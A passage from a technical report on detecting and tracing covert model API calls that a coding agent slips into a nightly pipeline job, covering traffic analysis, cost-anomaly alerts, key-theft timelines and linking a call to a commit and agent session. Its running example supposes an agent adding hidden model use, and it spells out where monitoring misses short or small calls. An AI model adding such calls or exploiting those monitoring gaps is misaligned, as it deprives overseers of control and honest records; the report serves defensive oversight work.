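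The detection rates transfer less well. Some Linux machines don't keep a DNS cache, so the one-to-five-minute window may not exist. Many runners also start fresh for one job and are deleted afterwards, so an hourly scan has little to examine. But a pipeline job usually contacts the same few services every night, while a developer's laptop might contact hundreds, so an unfamiliar destination is easier to notice on a runner if something records it.

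### What encrypted traffic reveals

A device on the network can't read an encrypted request, but it can record the size, direction and time of each packet. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) recorded 60,000 interactions by sending each of 60 prompts to ten models 100 times. They trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, to recognise the model from 168 traffic statistics per interaction. They also recorded 2,838 runs in which teams of agents worked on ten kinds of task.

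The classifier identified the model with 97.7 per cent balanced accuracy (the average success rate across the ten models), compared with 10 per cent for guessing. It identified the user's kind of prompt, out of six, 76.7 per cent of the time. That figure was 67.4 per cent in a stricter test that used only the reply traffic and in which the prompts were new to the classifier. For the agent teams, it identified the task with up to 90.7 per cent accuracy.

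The main clue is how a server streams its reply, sending each piece of text as soon as the model produces it. Statistics about these bursts of packets alone identified the model 94.2 per cent of the time. Traffic from a script that waits for the whole reply in one piece would probably reveal much less.

Accuracy also fell under unfamiliar conditions. When the prompts were reworded, accuracy in identifying the model fell from 93.2 to 69.5 per cent. When Pouryousef and colleagues trained the task classifier on teams organised in one way and tested it on teams organised in another, its accuracy fell from 83 to 52 per cent.

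More importantly, every recording came from one of the ten known models, so the test did not show whether the classifier can tell model traffic from other traffic. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) calls this a closed-world test and contrasts it with a more realistic open-world test, in which the traffic may come from something outside the known set. Monitoring a company's network is an open-world problem. The ten models were also small ones that the researchers ran on their own server, not commercial services.

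Even a perfect classifier would not identify the code that made the call, because the packet pattern comes from the model, the server and the text of the reply. If the report job and the translation job sent the same request to the same model, their traffic would look much the same. Pouryousef and colleagues withheld network addresses from the classifier. An organisation would have the addresses, but they identify only a machine or a shared network exit, which several jobs may use. Traffic analysis can therefore support the claim that a call happened, but the investigator needs other evidence to identify the workload and the commit.

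High accuracy can also hide poor detection. *ANT* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recorded 3,114 agent runs and tested 13 traffic classifiers on them. All 13 exceeded 90 per cent accuracy at separating malicious runs from harmless ones, yet seven found fewer than half of the malicious runs. The test set contained 189 harmless runs and 20 malicious ones, so a classifier that labelled every run harmless would have scored 90.4 per cent. One of the better classifiers found 85 per cent of the malicious runs and wrongly flagged 1.1 per cent of the harmless ones. At that rate, a company with 10,000 harmless runs a night would receive about 110 false alarms.

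### How far to trust a reseller's bill

Suppose the report script used a reseller, and the account's owner gives the investigator its usage history. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable such records are by sending identical requests to the official APIs and to 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both.

Five relays reported between about 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API for the same request. For one short question, the official API counted 36 tokens and two relays counted 4,416. The relays may have added their own instructions to each request or counted tokens differently. Some relays reported slightly fewer tokens than the official API for one of the models.

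Six relays let customers check their balance automatically. At all six, the deductions matched the listed price of the reported tokens to the cent. One of the six was among the five with large surpluses, so its customers paid for the extra tokens. The match doesn't show that the token counts are right, because each relay produces both the counts and the charges.

In the example, the script sends 48,000 input tokens a night. An extra 4,200 tokens would raise the reseller's figure by about 9 per cent, while an extra 60,000 would more than double it. An investigator who compared the bill with the length of the script's prompt might wrongly conclude that another program had made the call. The bill is therefore better evidence that somebody used the account on a given night than of how much text they sent.

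The bill may also name the wrong model. In the first round of tests, Wu and colleagues flagged nine of the 20 relays because their answers to factual and reasoning questions differed from the official model's. A relay might have substituted a cheaper model, but added instructions or different settings could also explain the difference. Four relays also returned tool requests even though the customer had switched tools off. This didn't happen when they repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later. A tool request in a relay's reply is therefore weak evidence that the script was running an agent. Wu and colleagues didn't choose the relays at random, so these counts aren't estimates for the whole market.

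### Catching a job that lasts one minute

Suppose the report job lasts one minute and its connection to the model stays open for 28 seconds, as it did in Tuesday's gateway log. An hourly scan at a random moment has a 1 in 60 chance of finding the process and a 0.8 per cent chance of finding the connection. Over seven nights, the chance of finding the process at least once would be about 11 per cent.

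That figure assumes the scan times vary randomly, which they rarely do. If the scan runs at half past every hour and the job at about 02:09, the scan will miss it every night. Canale and Soulis had the same problem on their bench, where all five administrator runs missed the intermittent agent because the scans kept happening just after it had closed its connection.

Scanning every minute would find the process every night but the connection on only about 47 per cent of nights. Agent Detector used about 0.4 seconds of processor time per scan, so scanning this often would add little load.

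A continuous log of outbound connections avoids the problem because it records even very brief ones. Amazon Web Services (AWS), for example, offers flow logs, which summarise the traffic of each network interface. According to AWS's *Flow log records*, each record covers up to ten minutes by default, or one minute if the customer chooses. AWS typically delivers the records to its log service in about five minutes and to file storage in about ten. The record of a connection that closed at 02:09:41 would arrive by about 02:16 with the faster settings and by about 02:30 with the slower ones. If a rule then raised an alert, the organisation could detect the connection in under half an hour.

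| Method | Chance of recording the one-minute job | What it identifies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly scan | About 1 in 60 for the process, less for the connection | The process, and sometimes the service | Almost every short job |
| Scan every minute | Certain for the process, about 47% for the connection | The process, and sometimes the service | Which service, on about half of nights |
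| Flow log | Close to certain | The machine and the remote address | The process, and any service behind a shared address |
| Outbound firewall with job labels | Close to certain | The domain, run, job, step and command | The account that paid for the call |
| Kernel-level monitoring on the runner | Close to certain | The process, and possibly the request's text | Anything on machines without the monitor |

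Flow logs record addresses instead of domain names, so shared delivery networks cause the same problem as before. The organisation can reduce this problem by also logging DNS lookups as they happen. Unlike the DNS cache, a stored log still shows hours later which name the machine looked up just before it connected.

Customers have had fewer ways to monitor traffic on GitHub's own runners. GitHub (2026) acknowledges that these runners allow unrestricted outbound access, and it is building a firewall that would record every request with its run, job, step and command. The firewall would sit outside the runner, so code with full control of the machine could not alter it. In March 2026, GitHub aimed to release a public preview in six to nine months. Customers can already place GitHub's runners inside their own network on Microsoft Azure and monitor the traffic there (GitHub, 2024). Some competitors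 already log connections. Chase announces in *Changelog #21* that the runner company Namespace records every outbound connection, grouped by domain, for workloads with its filtering switched on.

Monitoring on the runner gives more detail. *AgentSight* (2025) uses eBPF, which runs small, checked programs inside the operating system's kernel, to observe a program's system calls and the text it sends through encrypted connections. This would show which process made the call and the prompt it sent, though linking the process to Monday's agent session would need a label that was still attached when the call was made.

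If the script used a personal account, the connection log would show an ordinary connection to a familiar provider. The investigator can compare it with the organisation's usage report for the same minute. A connection to Anthropic at 02:09 with no tokens in the report suggests that the script used an outside account. The provider could also have refused the request, as it did in the Windows study, where synthetic agents connected to real APIs with invalid keys. A refusal is unlikely if the connection stays open for 28 seconds and receives a large reply. The comparison is less reliable if approved jobs use the same provider in the same minute, because their tokens could hide the missing usage.

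A model running locally makes no network calls that a connection log could record. But a runner that starts fresh every night has to download the model each time, unless its disk image already includes it. Model files often take up several gigabytes, so a nightly download from a model library would stand out in the connection log, although such libraries also host files for other purposes. If the disk image includes the model, the log will show no download, and the investigator has to examine the image or the processes on the machine.

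## Usage and cost anomalies, and how quickly they show

A deferred model call made through the organisation's own accounts leaves a record, but someone has to notice it. Most people check usage reports closely only when a bill seems too high or an automatic alert arrives. The detection delay, the time from the first deferred model call to an alert that someone can act on, can therefore range from a few minutes to several months for the same script.

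### Four parts of the delay

The delay is a sum of four periods:

detection delay = accumulation time + reporting lag + checking wait + response time.

Accumulation time is how long the extra usage takes to stand out from normal usage. Reporting lag is how long the provider takes to include a call in its usage figures. The checking wait is the time until a person or program next examines those figures. Response time is how long it then takes for someone who can act on the alert to see it. If an alert email arrives at 02:15 and nobody opens it until 09:00, the response time is 6 hours and 45 minutes.

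When calls come at random times, the wait between their usage figures appearing and the next check averages half the interval between checks. For a nightly job, the wait is about the same every night. If the figures for Tuesday's 02:09 call appear at 02:14 and a program checks them on the hour, the wait is 46 minutes.

These periods matter more when the code runs more often. The report job won't call the model again until early on Wednesday, so an alert at either 02:15 or 09:00 on Tuesday would come in time to prevent a second call. A production service that calls a model every second would make more than 24,000 calls between those two times.

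### Nothing to see before the first run

A merged change doesn't affect usage data until the new code first runs, which in the example is eleven hours after the merge. If the job ran monthly and someone merged the change the day after a run, the delay would be about a month. A model call in code that handles a rare error might not happen for a year.

Detection delay is measured from the first call, so it excludes the time the code was in the repository before that call. An organisation that detects every call within minutes could still have had the code for months, and a week without unexpected usage after a merge is no evidence that the change contains no model calls. Before the first call, only the code and the records of how it was written can reveal it. In a later investigation, the date of the first unexpected tokens is the latest possible date for the change, which may be much older.

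### How soon each record shows a call

Provider usage data is among the fastest signals. According to Anthropic, usage and cost data typically appears within five minutes of a request's completion, though it occasionally takes longer. A program can check it once a minute indefinitely. Several monitoring products, including Datadog and Grafana Cloud, can collect the data and raise alerts, so the organisation doesn't have to write its own program. Customers who buy the Claude Platform through AWS can't retrieve these reports by program and have to view them in Anthropic's console, so an anomaly can go unnoticed until someone next looks.

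Cloud companies also publish operational metrics, running counts that customers use mainly to keep their services working. AWS's *Monitor bedrock-runtime inference using CloudWatch metrics* lists those for Amazon Bedrock, which include successful requests, errors, and input and output tokens. *How to Create a CloudWatch Dashboard to Monitor Amazon Bedrock Inference Workloads*, a guide on the community site AWS re:Post, describes a dashboard that totals requests over one-minute periods. Google Cloud gives an example of a metric that it samples every 60 seconds and that can take another 240 seconds to become visible, a lag of up to five minutes, though these figures vary by metric.

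These metrics are available quickly but may give little information about the caller. Bedrock's main endpoint, the address programs send requests to, splits its counts by model and not by credential, so the metrics for Tuesday's call would show only that something in the AWS account had used Claude Opus 5.5. A newer endpoint also splits its counts by project, according to AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle inference using CloudWatch metrics*. Its counts are published separately, so alarms built on the older metrics don't cover its traffic, and an organisation that permits both endpoints needs alarms on both.

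Cost tools are slower because they usually wait for billing data. Google Cloud has shortened the wait for AI services by using estimated costs. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced this feature, called "early anomalies", in July. It compares each service's daily cost in a project with a baseline drawn from that project's history. Alerts should arrive 20 to 40 minutes after the usage, according to Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies*. Each alert lists the project and the three items that contributed most to the rise. The feature is still in preview. Google's broader project-level anomalies appear the next day.

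The table applies each signal to Tuesday's call, assuming in each row that the script used the provider listed and that the signal was sensitive enough to detect the call.

| Signal | Lag | Earliest notice of the 02:09 call | Weakness for small covert use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic usage data | Typically within 5 minutes | About 02:16 on Tuesday | The customer has to set up the alert |
| Cloud operational metrics | Up to 5 minutes in Google's example | About 02:16 on Tuesday | The counts may not separate callers |
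| Google Cloud early anomalies | 20 to 40 minutes | About 02:30 to 02:50 on Tuesday | Google sets the threshold, and customers can't change it |
| AWS Cost Anomaly Detection | Up to 24 hours | By about 02:10 on Wednesday | It needs 10 days of history for a new service |
| Monthly bill | Up to a month, plus the time to issue the bill | Early the next month | The charge is about $7 |

### AWS Cost Anomaly Detection

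AWS Cost Anomaly Detection learns a customer's usual spending and sends an alert when spending departs from it. According to AWS, it runs about three times a day, after AWS processes the billing data. That data can be up to 24 hours late, so an anomaly can take up to 24 hours to detect. In the example, the alert might come just after the report job calls the model a second time.

A new monitor can take 24 hours to start detecting anomalies, and the tool first needs 10 days of usage history for any service the customer has just subscribed to. The 10-day wait is a problem for deferred calls. If nobody in the organisation used Bedrock before Tuesday, the tool can't flag the report job's calls for 10 days, and by then the history consists of those calls, so a steady new cost could pass as normal. A small fixed budget for Bedrock would suit this case better because it doesn't depend on history.

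In November 2025, AWS changed how its cost anomaly detection tool compares costs (AWS, 2025). The tool used to compare the current, incomplete calendar day with full past days. It now compares the most recent 24 hours with the same 24-hour period on earlier days. Suppose a team normally spends $10 an hour, or $240 a day, and a faulty job adds $60 at 02:00. At 06:00 the calendar day's total is only $120, and it doesn't pass $240 until after 18:00. The total for the most recent 24 hours reaches $300 as soon as the billing data includes the extra $60. In this case, the change shortens the wait for spending to exceed the usual daily total by up to 16 hours, but it doesn't make the billing data arrive any sooner.

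Until August 2026 the tool did not monitor Claude on Bedrock, because AWS billed it as a third-party product. AWS advised setting a budget for such charges instead. AWS (2026) then extended the tool to third-party models on Bedrock, with no setup required, except in its GovCloud and China regions. The absence of an alert in spring 2026 is therefore not evidence that nobody was using Claude through Bedrock.

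The alert ranks causes by their effect in dollars, across service, account, region and type of usage, but it doesn't identify the program. Because the tool is designed to find unexpectedly large charges, it is also unlikely to flag 23 cents a night unless the account normally spends almost nothing.

### A credential that should be idle

Detection is fastest when the expected usage is zero, because the alert needs no statistics. Suppose an administrator gave the report job its own credential for a feature that the team later dropped. The job has no reason to call a model, so the alert can fire in any minute when its token count is above zero.

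Tuesday's call runs from 02:09:13 to 02:09:41. With a five-minute lag, its tokens appear by 02:14:41, and a program that checks every minute finds them by 02:15:41, about six and a half minutes after the call began. The accumulation time is zero because one call is enough. The program should reread the past few hours at each check, because a late record may belong to a minute it has already checked.

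The same rule works on a shared credential for any model that none of the credential's programs should be using. It fails in the running example because the translation job already uses Claude Opus 5.5. Someone also has to decide in advance which credentials should be idle and update that list whenever a team legitimately starts using one.

### A small excess on a busy key

Suppose instead that the report job uses the data team's shared key. The 40 jobs' total usage between 02:00 and 03:00 varies from night to night with a standard deviation of 100,000 tokens. The script's 50,000 tokens put Tuesday half a standard deviation above the average. If usage is normally distributed, 31 per cent of ordinary nights are at least that high, so nobody could tell from the total that Tuesday was unusual.

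The excess becomes clearer when the team averages many nights, because random ups and downs tend to cancel while the script's contribution stays the same. The uncertainty in an average over n nights, called its standard error, is 100,000/√n tokens. For the excess to equal three standard errors, a common threshold for calling a difference real,

50,000 = 3 × 100,000/√n,

so

n = (3 × 100,000/50,000)² = 36 nights.

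By then the script has used 1.8 million tokens, at a cost of about $8.35.

This calculation assumes that the team knows the true average and standard deviation of usage without the script, that each night's usage is independent of the others, and that the script adds the same amount each time while nothing else changes. Even then, the measured excess has only an even chance of reaching the threshold after 36 nights, because the expected excess at that point is exactly three standard errors. A 90 per cent chance takes 74 nights.

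A known average is the most doubtful of these assumptions, because a team has to estimate it from past nights, and that estimate has an error of its own. With m nights of history, the condition becomes

1/n + 1/m = 1/36.

A team with 360 nights of history needs 40 nights of new data for the expected excess to reach three standard errors, and a team with 72 nights of history needs another 72. With 36 or fewer nights of history, the expected excess never reaches three standard errors, however long the team waits, because the old average is too uncertain. Few shared keys have a full year of stable usage, because teams add jobs and change models.

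Nights may not be independent either. If busy nights tend to follow each other, each new night adds less information. A correlation of 0.3 between one night and the next, fading over the following nights, would raise the number of nights needed from 36 to about 67. Comparing Tuesdays with Tuesdays removes a weekly pattern but leaves only one comparison a week.

The number of nights depends on the square of the noise, so a modest reduction in noise saves a lot of time.

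| Standard deviation at that hour | Nights until 50,000 extra tokens equal three standard errors |
|---|---|
| 25,000 tokens | 3 |
| 50,000 tokens | 9 |
| 100,000 tokens | 36 |
| 200,000 tokens | 144 |

Dividing the 40 jobs among eight keys would cut the wait from 36 nights to about five, if the jobs vary independently and by similar amounts. This benefit is separate from knowing which workload made the call. If two or three large jobs cause most of the variation, moving those to their own keys would shorten the wait nearly as much.

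A shorter time bucket can also help. If the variation were spread evenly and independently over the hour, the standard deviation for one minute would be about 12,900 tokens, and 50,000 extra tokens at 02:09 would stand out on the first night. But real jobs send their requests in bursts, so a single minute can be much noisier than that. The report job also starts at a different minute each night, so a program would have to check all 60 minutes, which gives it 60 chances of a false alarm.

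If a tool computes its baseline from the most recent month, the script's own tokens gradually enter that baseline, and after a month the tool treats them as normal. A baseline fixed at a date before the suspected change works better for small, steady use.

### False alarms across 200 keys

An organisation has to watch all its keys, not just one. Suppose it has 200 and checks each one every hour for usage more than three standard deviations above normal for that hour. If usage is normally distributed, an ordinary hour exceeds the threshold with a probability of 0.00135. The expected number of false alarms is then

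200 × 24 × 0.00135 ≈ 6.5 a day.

The average holds even if usage tends to rise on the keys together, but the alarms will come in clusters, for example at the end of a month when many reports run. Hours of extreme usage are often more common than a normal distribution would predict. If one ordinary hour in 200 exceeded the threshold, there would be 24 false alarms a day.

These alarms would also do little to help find the report script. On the shared key, its 50,000 tokens raise the chance of an alarm in the hour it runs from 0.1 to 0.6 per cent. Over 36 nights, the chance of at least one alarm during that hour is about 20 per cent, while the organisation would receive more than 230 false alarms. Someone who opened the right alarm would have little reason to think it was different from the false ones.

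Raising the threshold to four standard deviations reduces false alarms to about one a week, but the script would then trigger an alarm on only one night in about 4,300. An hourly threshold suits large, sudden changes. To detect a small, steady excess, the team needs the long average, ideally applied to a short list of keys held by jobs that run agent-written code. Idle credentials should have a separate threshold of zero, so that any use triggers an alarm, which produces hardly any false alarms.

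### From an alert to an explanation

AWS says in *Introducing AI-Powered Cost Investigations For Cost Anomalies* that a complex cost anomaly can take hours or days to explain, partly because the finance team that receives the alert often can't read the audit logs and the engineers who can are on another team. Its new tool searches the cost data and the audit log together and aims to find the cause within minutes. In AWS's invented example, an engineer confirms that a forgotten load test raised database costs, and the process takes about 20 minutes from alert to fix.

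At 20 minutes each, 6.5 false alarms a day take more than two hours of work. If each took half a day, a small team would soon stop looking, and there would be no limit on how long a genuine alarm went unanswered. The AWS example is also an easy case, because the unusual spending was 12 times the normal level, it had a single cause, and the engineer recognised it straight away. With a smaller amount, such as 23 cents in a report job, someone who asks may be told that the job has always cost something.

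Someone can act on an alert before it is fully explained. An engineer could pause the report job on Tuesday morning and investigate afterwards, provided the organisation has already decided who may pause what.

### What large thefts show about alert speed

The best-documented delays come from people whose keys were stolen. In February 2026, a thief used the Google API key of a three-person software company in Mexico. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges* reports that charges reached $82,314.44 in 48 hours, compared with the usual $180 a month. Maruccia's *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reports that most of the charges came from two Gemini 3 Pro models, one for text and one for images, on 11 and 12 February.

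At an even rate, that is about $1,700 an hour, so the thief would have passed the company's normal monthly spending in roughly six minutes. An alert delayed by 40 minutes would have come after about $1,100 of charges, and one delayed by 24 hours after about $41,000. The charges occurred over 48 hours, but the reports don't give the time when the company noticed them, so the actual detection delay is unknown.

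In a second case, zanbezi's post on Google's developer forum, *Unexpected €54k billing spike in 13 hours*, describes a project on Firebase, Google's platform for building apps. Soon after the team added a small AI feature, somebody began sending automated Gemini requests with the project's browser key. The team had set a budget alert at €80 and a cost anomaly alert, but both arrived a few hours late. Costs stood at about €28,000 by the time the team reacted, and charges that had not yet appeared brought the final bill to more than €54,000.

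At the average rate, the thief would have passed the €80 budget alert in little more than a minute, so lowering it to €1 would have gained the team only about a minute. Nearly all of the delay came from reporting lag, the wait for a check, and the team's response time in the middle of the night. The missing €26,000 represents about six hours of usage at that rate, which is roughly how far behind the cost figures were.

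A fast response can't prevent charges that build up before the billing figures arrive. TechRadar describes a developer who revoked a stolen key within minutes of a billing alert, but the charges had already reached $15,400.

The most precise timeline comes from Lúcio (2026), who owns a website for a family tyre shop in Brazil. In *Unrestricted API key + AI Studio silently enabled Gemini*, he reconstructed a theft from Google's operational metrics, which recorded nearly all of about 594,000 calls under one key. He had created the key in 2021 to display maps, and it gained access to Gemini when he enabled that service for another purpose.

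| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 and 9 June 2026 | One call a day |
| 10 June, 12:00 | A test of 104 calls |
| 15:00 to 16:00 | 515,226 calls |
| 15:22 | Google makes the first of four charges to the shop's credit card |
| 16:00 to 17:00 | 78,886 calls |
| Two hours after the attack | Google sends an automated alert about suspicious activity |
| 20:23 | Lúcio disables the service |

Lúcio first said the billing data took about 10 hours to appear, and later said about 32. The first Google support agent couldn't see the incident. The credit card warning came before any of Google's alerts, and another user in zanbezi's thread also learned of a $6,486.81 charge from a bank.

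The two calls on 8 and 9 June matter more for covert use than the half million that followed. Nobody had a reason to call a model with a maps key, so an alert on any model call from that key could have fired two days before the attack. The metrics recorded those calls, and Lúcio found them afterwards. No cost tool would have reacted to one call a day, and an agent-written script might well call a model about that often.

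Thefts can also be slow. In *Unexpected Gemini API Billing Spike*, a user reports a $6,909 bill for about a month of calls they had not made. Google received more than a billion requests under the key and refused 99 per cent of them for exceeding the rate limit. An alarm on refused requests would probably have caught this long before the bill did. Token and cost reports may omit refused requests, so a team that wants this warning also has to monitor error counts.

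These are the victims' own accounts, and most were asking Google for a refund when they wrote them. Lúcio's times are the most reliable because they come from the metrics. Even if every figure is exact, the large thefts show only how fast alerts arrive, because the spending became noticeable almost immediately. A 455-fold rise stands out at once on any key. Small covert use is harder to detect because its cost takes time to build up, and the report script would need about 970 years to cost as much as the Mexican theft. The callers in these thefts were also outsiders who wanted free computing, so none of the cases measures how long an agent's covert use of a model goes unnoticed.

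### Budget alerts and spending caps

A budget alert sends a message when spending passes a set amount, while a spending cap also stops the service. A cap removes the delay of waiting for a person to respond, but not the lag in reporting usage. Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts that lag at about 10 minutes for caps on Gemini projects, and customers pay for whatever they use in the meantime. At the average rate of the Firebase theft, ten minutes of usage would have cost about €690. A Google employee in zanbezi's thread describes a $250 monthly cap for customers on the lowest paid tier. With that cap, the total loss would have stayed below €1,000.

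Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets* describes the billing service's own caps. Each covers one service in one project for a calendar month. Google emails the administrators when spending passes 50, 80 and 100 per cent of the amount, then pauses the service until the next month unless someone lifts the cap. Requests already in progress are allowed to finish. If someone lifts the cap, it won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount. Google uses estimated costs for AI services, because actual costs usually take up to a day to appear and sometimes longer.

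For small covert use, the amount matters more than the speed. Suppose the report script used Gemini at the same 23 cents a night, in its own project with a monthly cap of $5. The first email would arrive after the 11th night and the second after the 18th, and the service would stop after the 22nd. The count resets each month, so if the script first ran on the 15th of a 30-day month, it would spend only $3.71 by the end of the month and the team would get a single email. In a shared project with a cap of several thousand dollars, the script's spending would always be too small to notice.

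A low cap therefore works best on a project where model use should be rare or absent, because there the 50 per cent email is itself a useful alarm. On a shared project, a cap can also block legitimate use. Rastgar reports in *Unexpected Gemini API charges via Firebase API key* that a single burst of abuse triggered a monthly cap of 5,000 Canadian dollars and paused the service for legitimate users. If the report script and a customer-facing service shared a project, a fault in the script could stop both, and the team would probably raise the cap to prevent a repeat.

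## Tracing a call to a commit and an agent session

Once the investigator knows that the report job made Tuesday's call, they need to find out who or what added the call to the job's code. To do this, they go from the job's runtime records to the history of its code, and then to the agent's own records.

### Four steps from the report job to Monday's session

| Step | Where to look | Result for Tuesday's call |
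|---|---|---|
| Workload to deployed commit | The pipeline's log of the run | The newest commit on the main branch after Monday's merge |
| Deployed commit to the line or setting that makes the call | The code at that commit | The function that sends the day's figures to a model |
| Line to introducing commit | The repository's history | The agent's commit from Monday |
| Introducing commit to agent session | Attribution records, the pull request, session transcripts | The agent's run on Monday |

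The pipeline's log shows which commit the job fetched, and the sha field in the job's identity token should normally match it. To find the line that makes the call, the investigator searches the code at that commit for the provider's address, the model's name and the client library. Searching the current code would miss the call if somebody had since removed it.

If the search finds nothing, a library may be sending the request, or the code may be reading the address from a setting. The investigator can run the deployed version in an isolated environment and list the functions that are active when the connection opens. The list normally begins in the script and ends in the client library, so it shows both the line responsible and the package that sent the request.

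An easy check is to trace two calls from different nights. Tuesday's and Thursday's calls have different deployed commits but should lead to the same introducing commit. If they seem to have different origins, the investigator has probably stopped at the deployed commit.

### Signed build records for production services

A production service may run for weeks from one container image, and the deployment records may identify that image only by its digest, a hash of its contents. The investigator then needs a record that links the digest to a commit. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an open specification that includes a format for such records, called provenance. The system that builds the image produces the provenance.

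1. Read the running image's digest from the deployment records.
2. Find the provenance that lists the same digest under "subject", the field for the build's outputs.
3. Check the signature, and check that the signer is entitled to sign for the build platform named in the record.
4. Read the Git commit under "resolvedDependencies", the field for the files that the build fetched.

The provenance also lists the parameters passed to the build, such as the repository and branch. The branch alone isn't enough to identify the commit, because "main" refers to a different commit after every merge. The provenance may also include an identifier for the build run, which can lead to the build's log.

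How far to trust the record depends on how the organisation produced it. SLSA's *Build* page defines three levels above zero. Level 1 requires provenance to exist, which helps with honest mistakes. Level 2 requires a hosted build platform to sign the provenance, which protects against tampering after the build. Level 3 requires a hardened platform that also protects against tampering during the build. Level 3 is worth having here because agent-written code may run during the build.

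Even at the third level, the list of fetched files is only "best effort", and it covers only what the build used, not what the program downloads after it starts. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026), a paper from the software company JFrog, explains that a valid signature shows that a particular signer produced the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the statement is true or complete. The paper also points out that build provenance doesn't link a commit to the agent session behind it, so for a production service it settles only the first of the four steps.

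### Why git blame can point to the wrong commit

The usual tool for the third step is `git blame`, which shows the last commit to change each line of a file. If nobody has changed a line since Monday, that is the introducing commit. But if the colleague also renames a variable on Wednesday, and that variable is used in the line that sends the request, `git blame` shows Wednesday's commit and the colleague's name instead. It can ignore changes to spacing and skip commits on a prepared list, but neither option helps with a renamed variable.

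A better method is to search the history for the first appearance of text the call needs, such as the provider's address. `git log -S` lists the commits that changed how many times the text occurs, and the oldest is usually the one to examine. `git log -L` follows a range of lines back through its edits.

`git blame` shows only lines that still exist, so it can miss a commit that caused a call by deleting code. Suppose the script already contained the model call last year, behind a check that kept it switched off, and the agent deleted the check on Monday. The agent's commit caused the call, but `git blame` would attribute it to last year's author.

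Testing old versions with `git bisect` can find the deletion. The command repeatedly halves the range of suspect commits, so 200 commits need about eight tests. In each test, the investigator runs one version in isolation and watches for an outgoing request, as in the counterfactual test for whether a change triggered a call. The method assumes the call stayed in place once it appeared. If someone removed it and later restored it, the search may end at either change.

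The name that `git blame` shows is also weak evidence. A participant in the LLVM compiler project's forum discussion *Attributing a commit to a different author* notes that people can set the author of a local commit to almost any text. The author is a supplied field, like a tag in a gateway's log. Even an accurate author field names an account, which a person and an agent may share. The software consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) observes that `git blame` doesn't record whether a person, an AI or both made a change.

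### Markers and session transcripts

Some agents mark their work by committing under their own account, adding a "Co-authored-by" line to the commit message, or using a recognisable branch name. A missing marker is poor evidence that a person wrote the code, because users can switch the markers off and some projects' instruction files tell agents never to sign a commit. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) studied public GitHub repositories as they stood in October 2025 and found that more than 40 per cent of the projects with signs of agent use had no such signs in their commits.

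Markers usually identify the product, such as Claude Code, but not the session. OpenAI's Codex also puts a link to the session's detailed record in the pull request, but Robbes and colleagues note that opening it requires an OpenAI login. An investigator may therefore need access to the account of whoever started the session.

If no record links the commit to a session, the most direct method is to search the organisation's session transcripts for the line of code. If a transcript shows the agent writing this function at 14:20 on Monday, and GitHub received the commit at 14:31, that is strong evidence that the session produced the commit. The search can miss the session if a formatting tool rewrote the code before the commit, or if the agent ran a command that generated the file instead of writing the text itself. The text may also match more than one session if several worked from the same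 template.

### Agent Trace

An agreed format for recording the link would make this searching unnecessary. Cursor, the company behind the code editor of the same name, proposes one in *Agent Trace* (2026). Version 0.1.0, dated January 2026, is a request for comments. Each record identifies which lines of which files came from which agent conversation. The table shows what a record of Monday's change might contain.

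| Part of the record | Required? | Invented value |
|---|---|---|
| Version, identifier and time of the record | Yes | 0.1.0, a random identifier, Monday at 14:20 |
| Revision | No | The agent's commit |
| Tool | No | The agent's name and version |
| File path | Yes | report.py |
| Conversation link | No | The address of Monday's session |
| Contributor | No | "ai", with the model's name |
| Line range | Yes | Lines 40 to 58 |
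| Content hash | No | A short code computed from those lines |

The two fields an investigator most needs, the revision and the conversation link, are optional. The specification's smallest valid record shows only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file. An organisation that adopts the format should make both fields compulsory in its own tools. A strict checker would also reject the specification's own examples, because they use the version number 0.1.0 and the schema allows only two-part numbers such as 1.0.

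Cursor describes a three-step lookup.

1. Use `git blame` to find the revision that last touched the line.
2. Find the trace record for that revision and file.
3. Find the range in the record that contains the line.

Line numbers in a record refer to the file at that revision, so the investigator needs the line's position in that version, which `git blame` can also show.

The lookup starts with `git blame`, so it has the same weakness. After the colleague renames the variable, the first step leads to Wednesday's commit. The second step then finds either no record or the record of the colleague's work, even though Monday's record is intact. An investigator should therefore find the commit that introduced the code some other way and start at the second step.

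If someone moves the function unchanged to another file, its content hash stays the same, so a tool can recognise it there. But the hash covers the whole range, so changing one character on any of the 19 lines produces a different hash. The specification's examples use a fast hash, MurmurHash3. A match is good evidence that the text is the same, but MurmurHash3 wasn't designed to resist deliberate forgery, so it doesn't protect the record from tampering.

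The specification leaves three matters to implementers. It doesn't prescribe where to store records, so they could go in local files, a database, or Git notes, which are short texts attached to commits. It has no rule for merges or for rebasing, which rewrites commits onto a new starting point and gives them new identifiers. It says the agent should still be credited for code that its script generates, and suggests comparing the files before and after the script runs. That works during the agent's session, but if a pipeline job runs the script overnight and commits the result, there is no "before" version to compare unless the job saves one.

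Adoption seems early. In January, *Agent Trace* (2026), a post by Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, listed Cloudflare, Vercel, Google's Jules, Amp, OpenCode and Git AI among the specification's supporters. In April, Thoughtworks reported early support in the tools Cline and OpenCode and described Git AI as an implementation. It put the specification in its "Assess" category and recommended that teams evaluate tools that use it.

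The tools may not yet have converged on one format. *Tracybot* (Albu, Araújo Veras Rosa et al., October 2026) compares tools that link code to prompts (Git AI, Cursor Blame, PromptTrace and the paper's own tool), and the comparison doesn't mention Agent Trace. It covers what developers see in their editors, so some of the tools might still export the Agent Trace format. An investigator will probably have to read whatever format the agent's tooling produced.

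### Keeping the link through later changes

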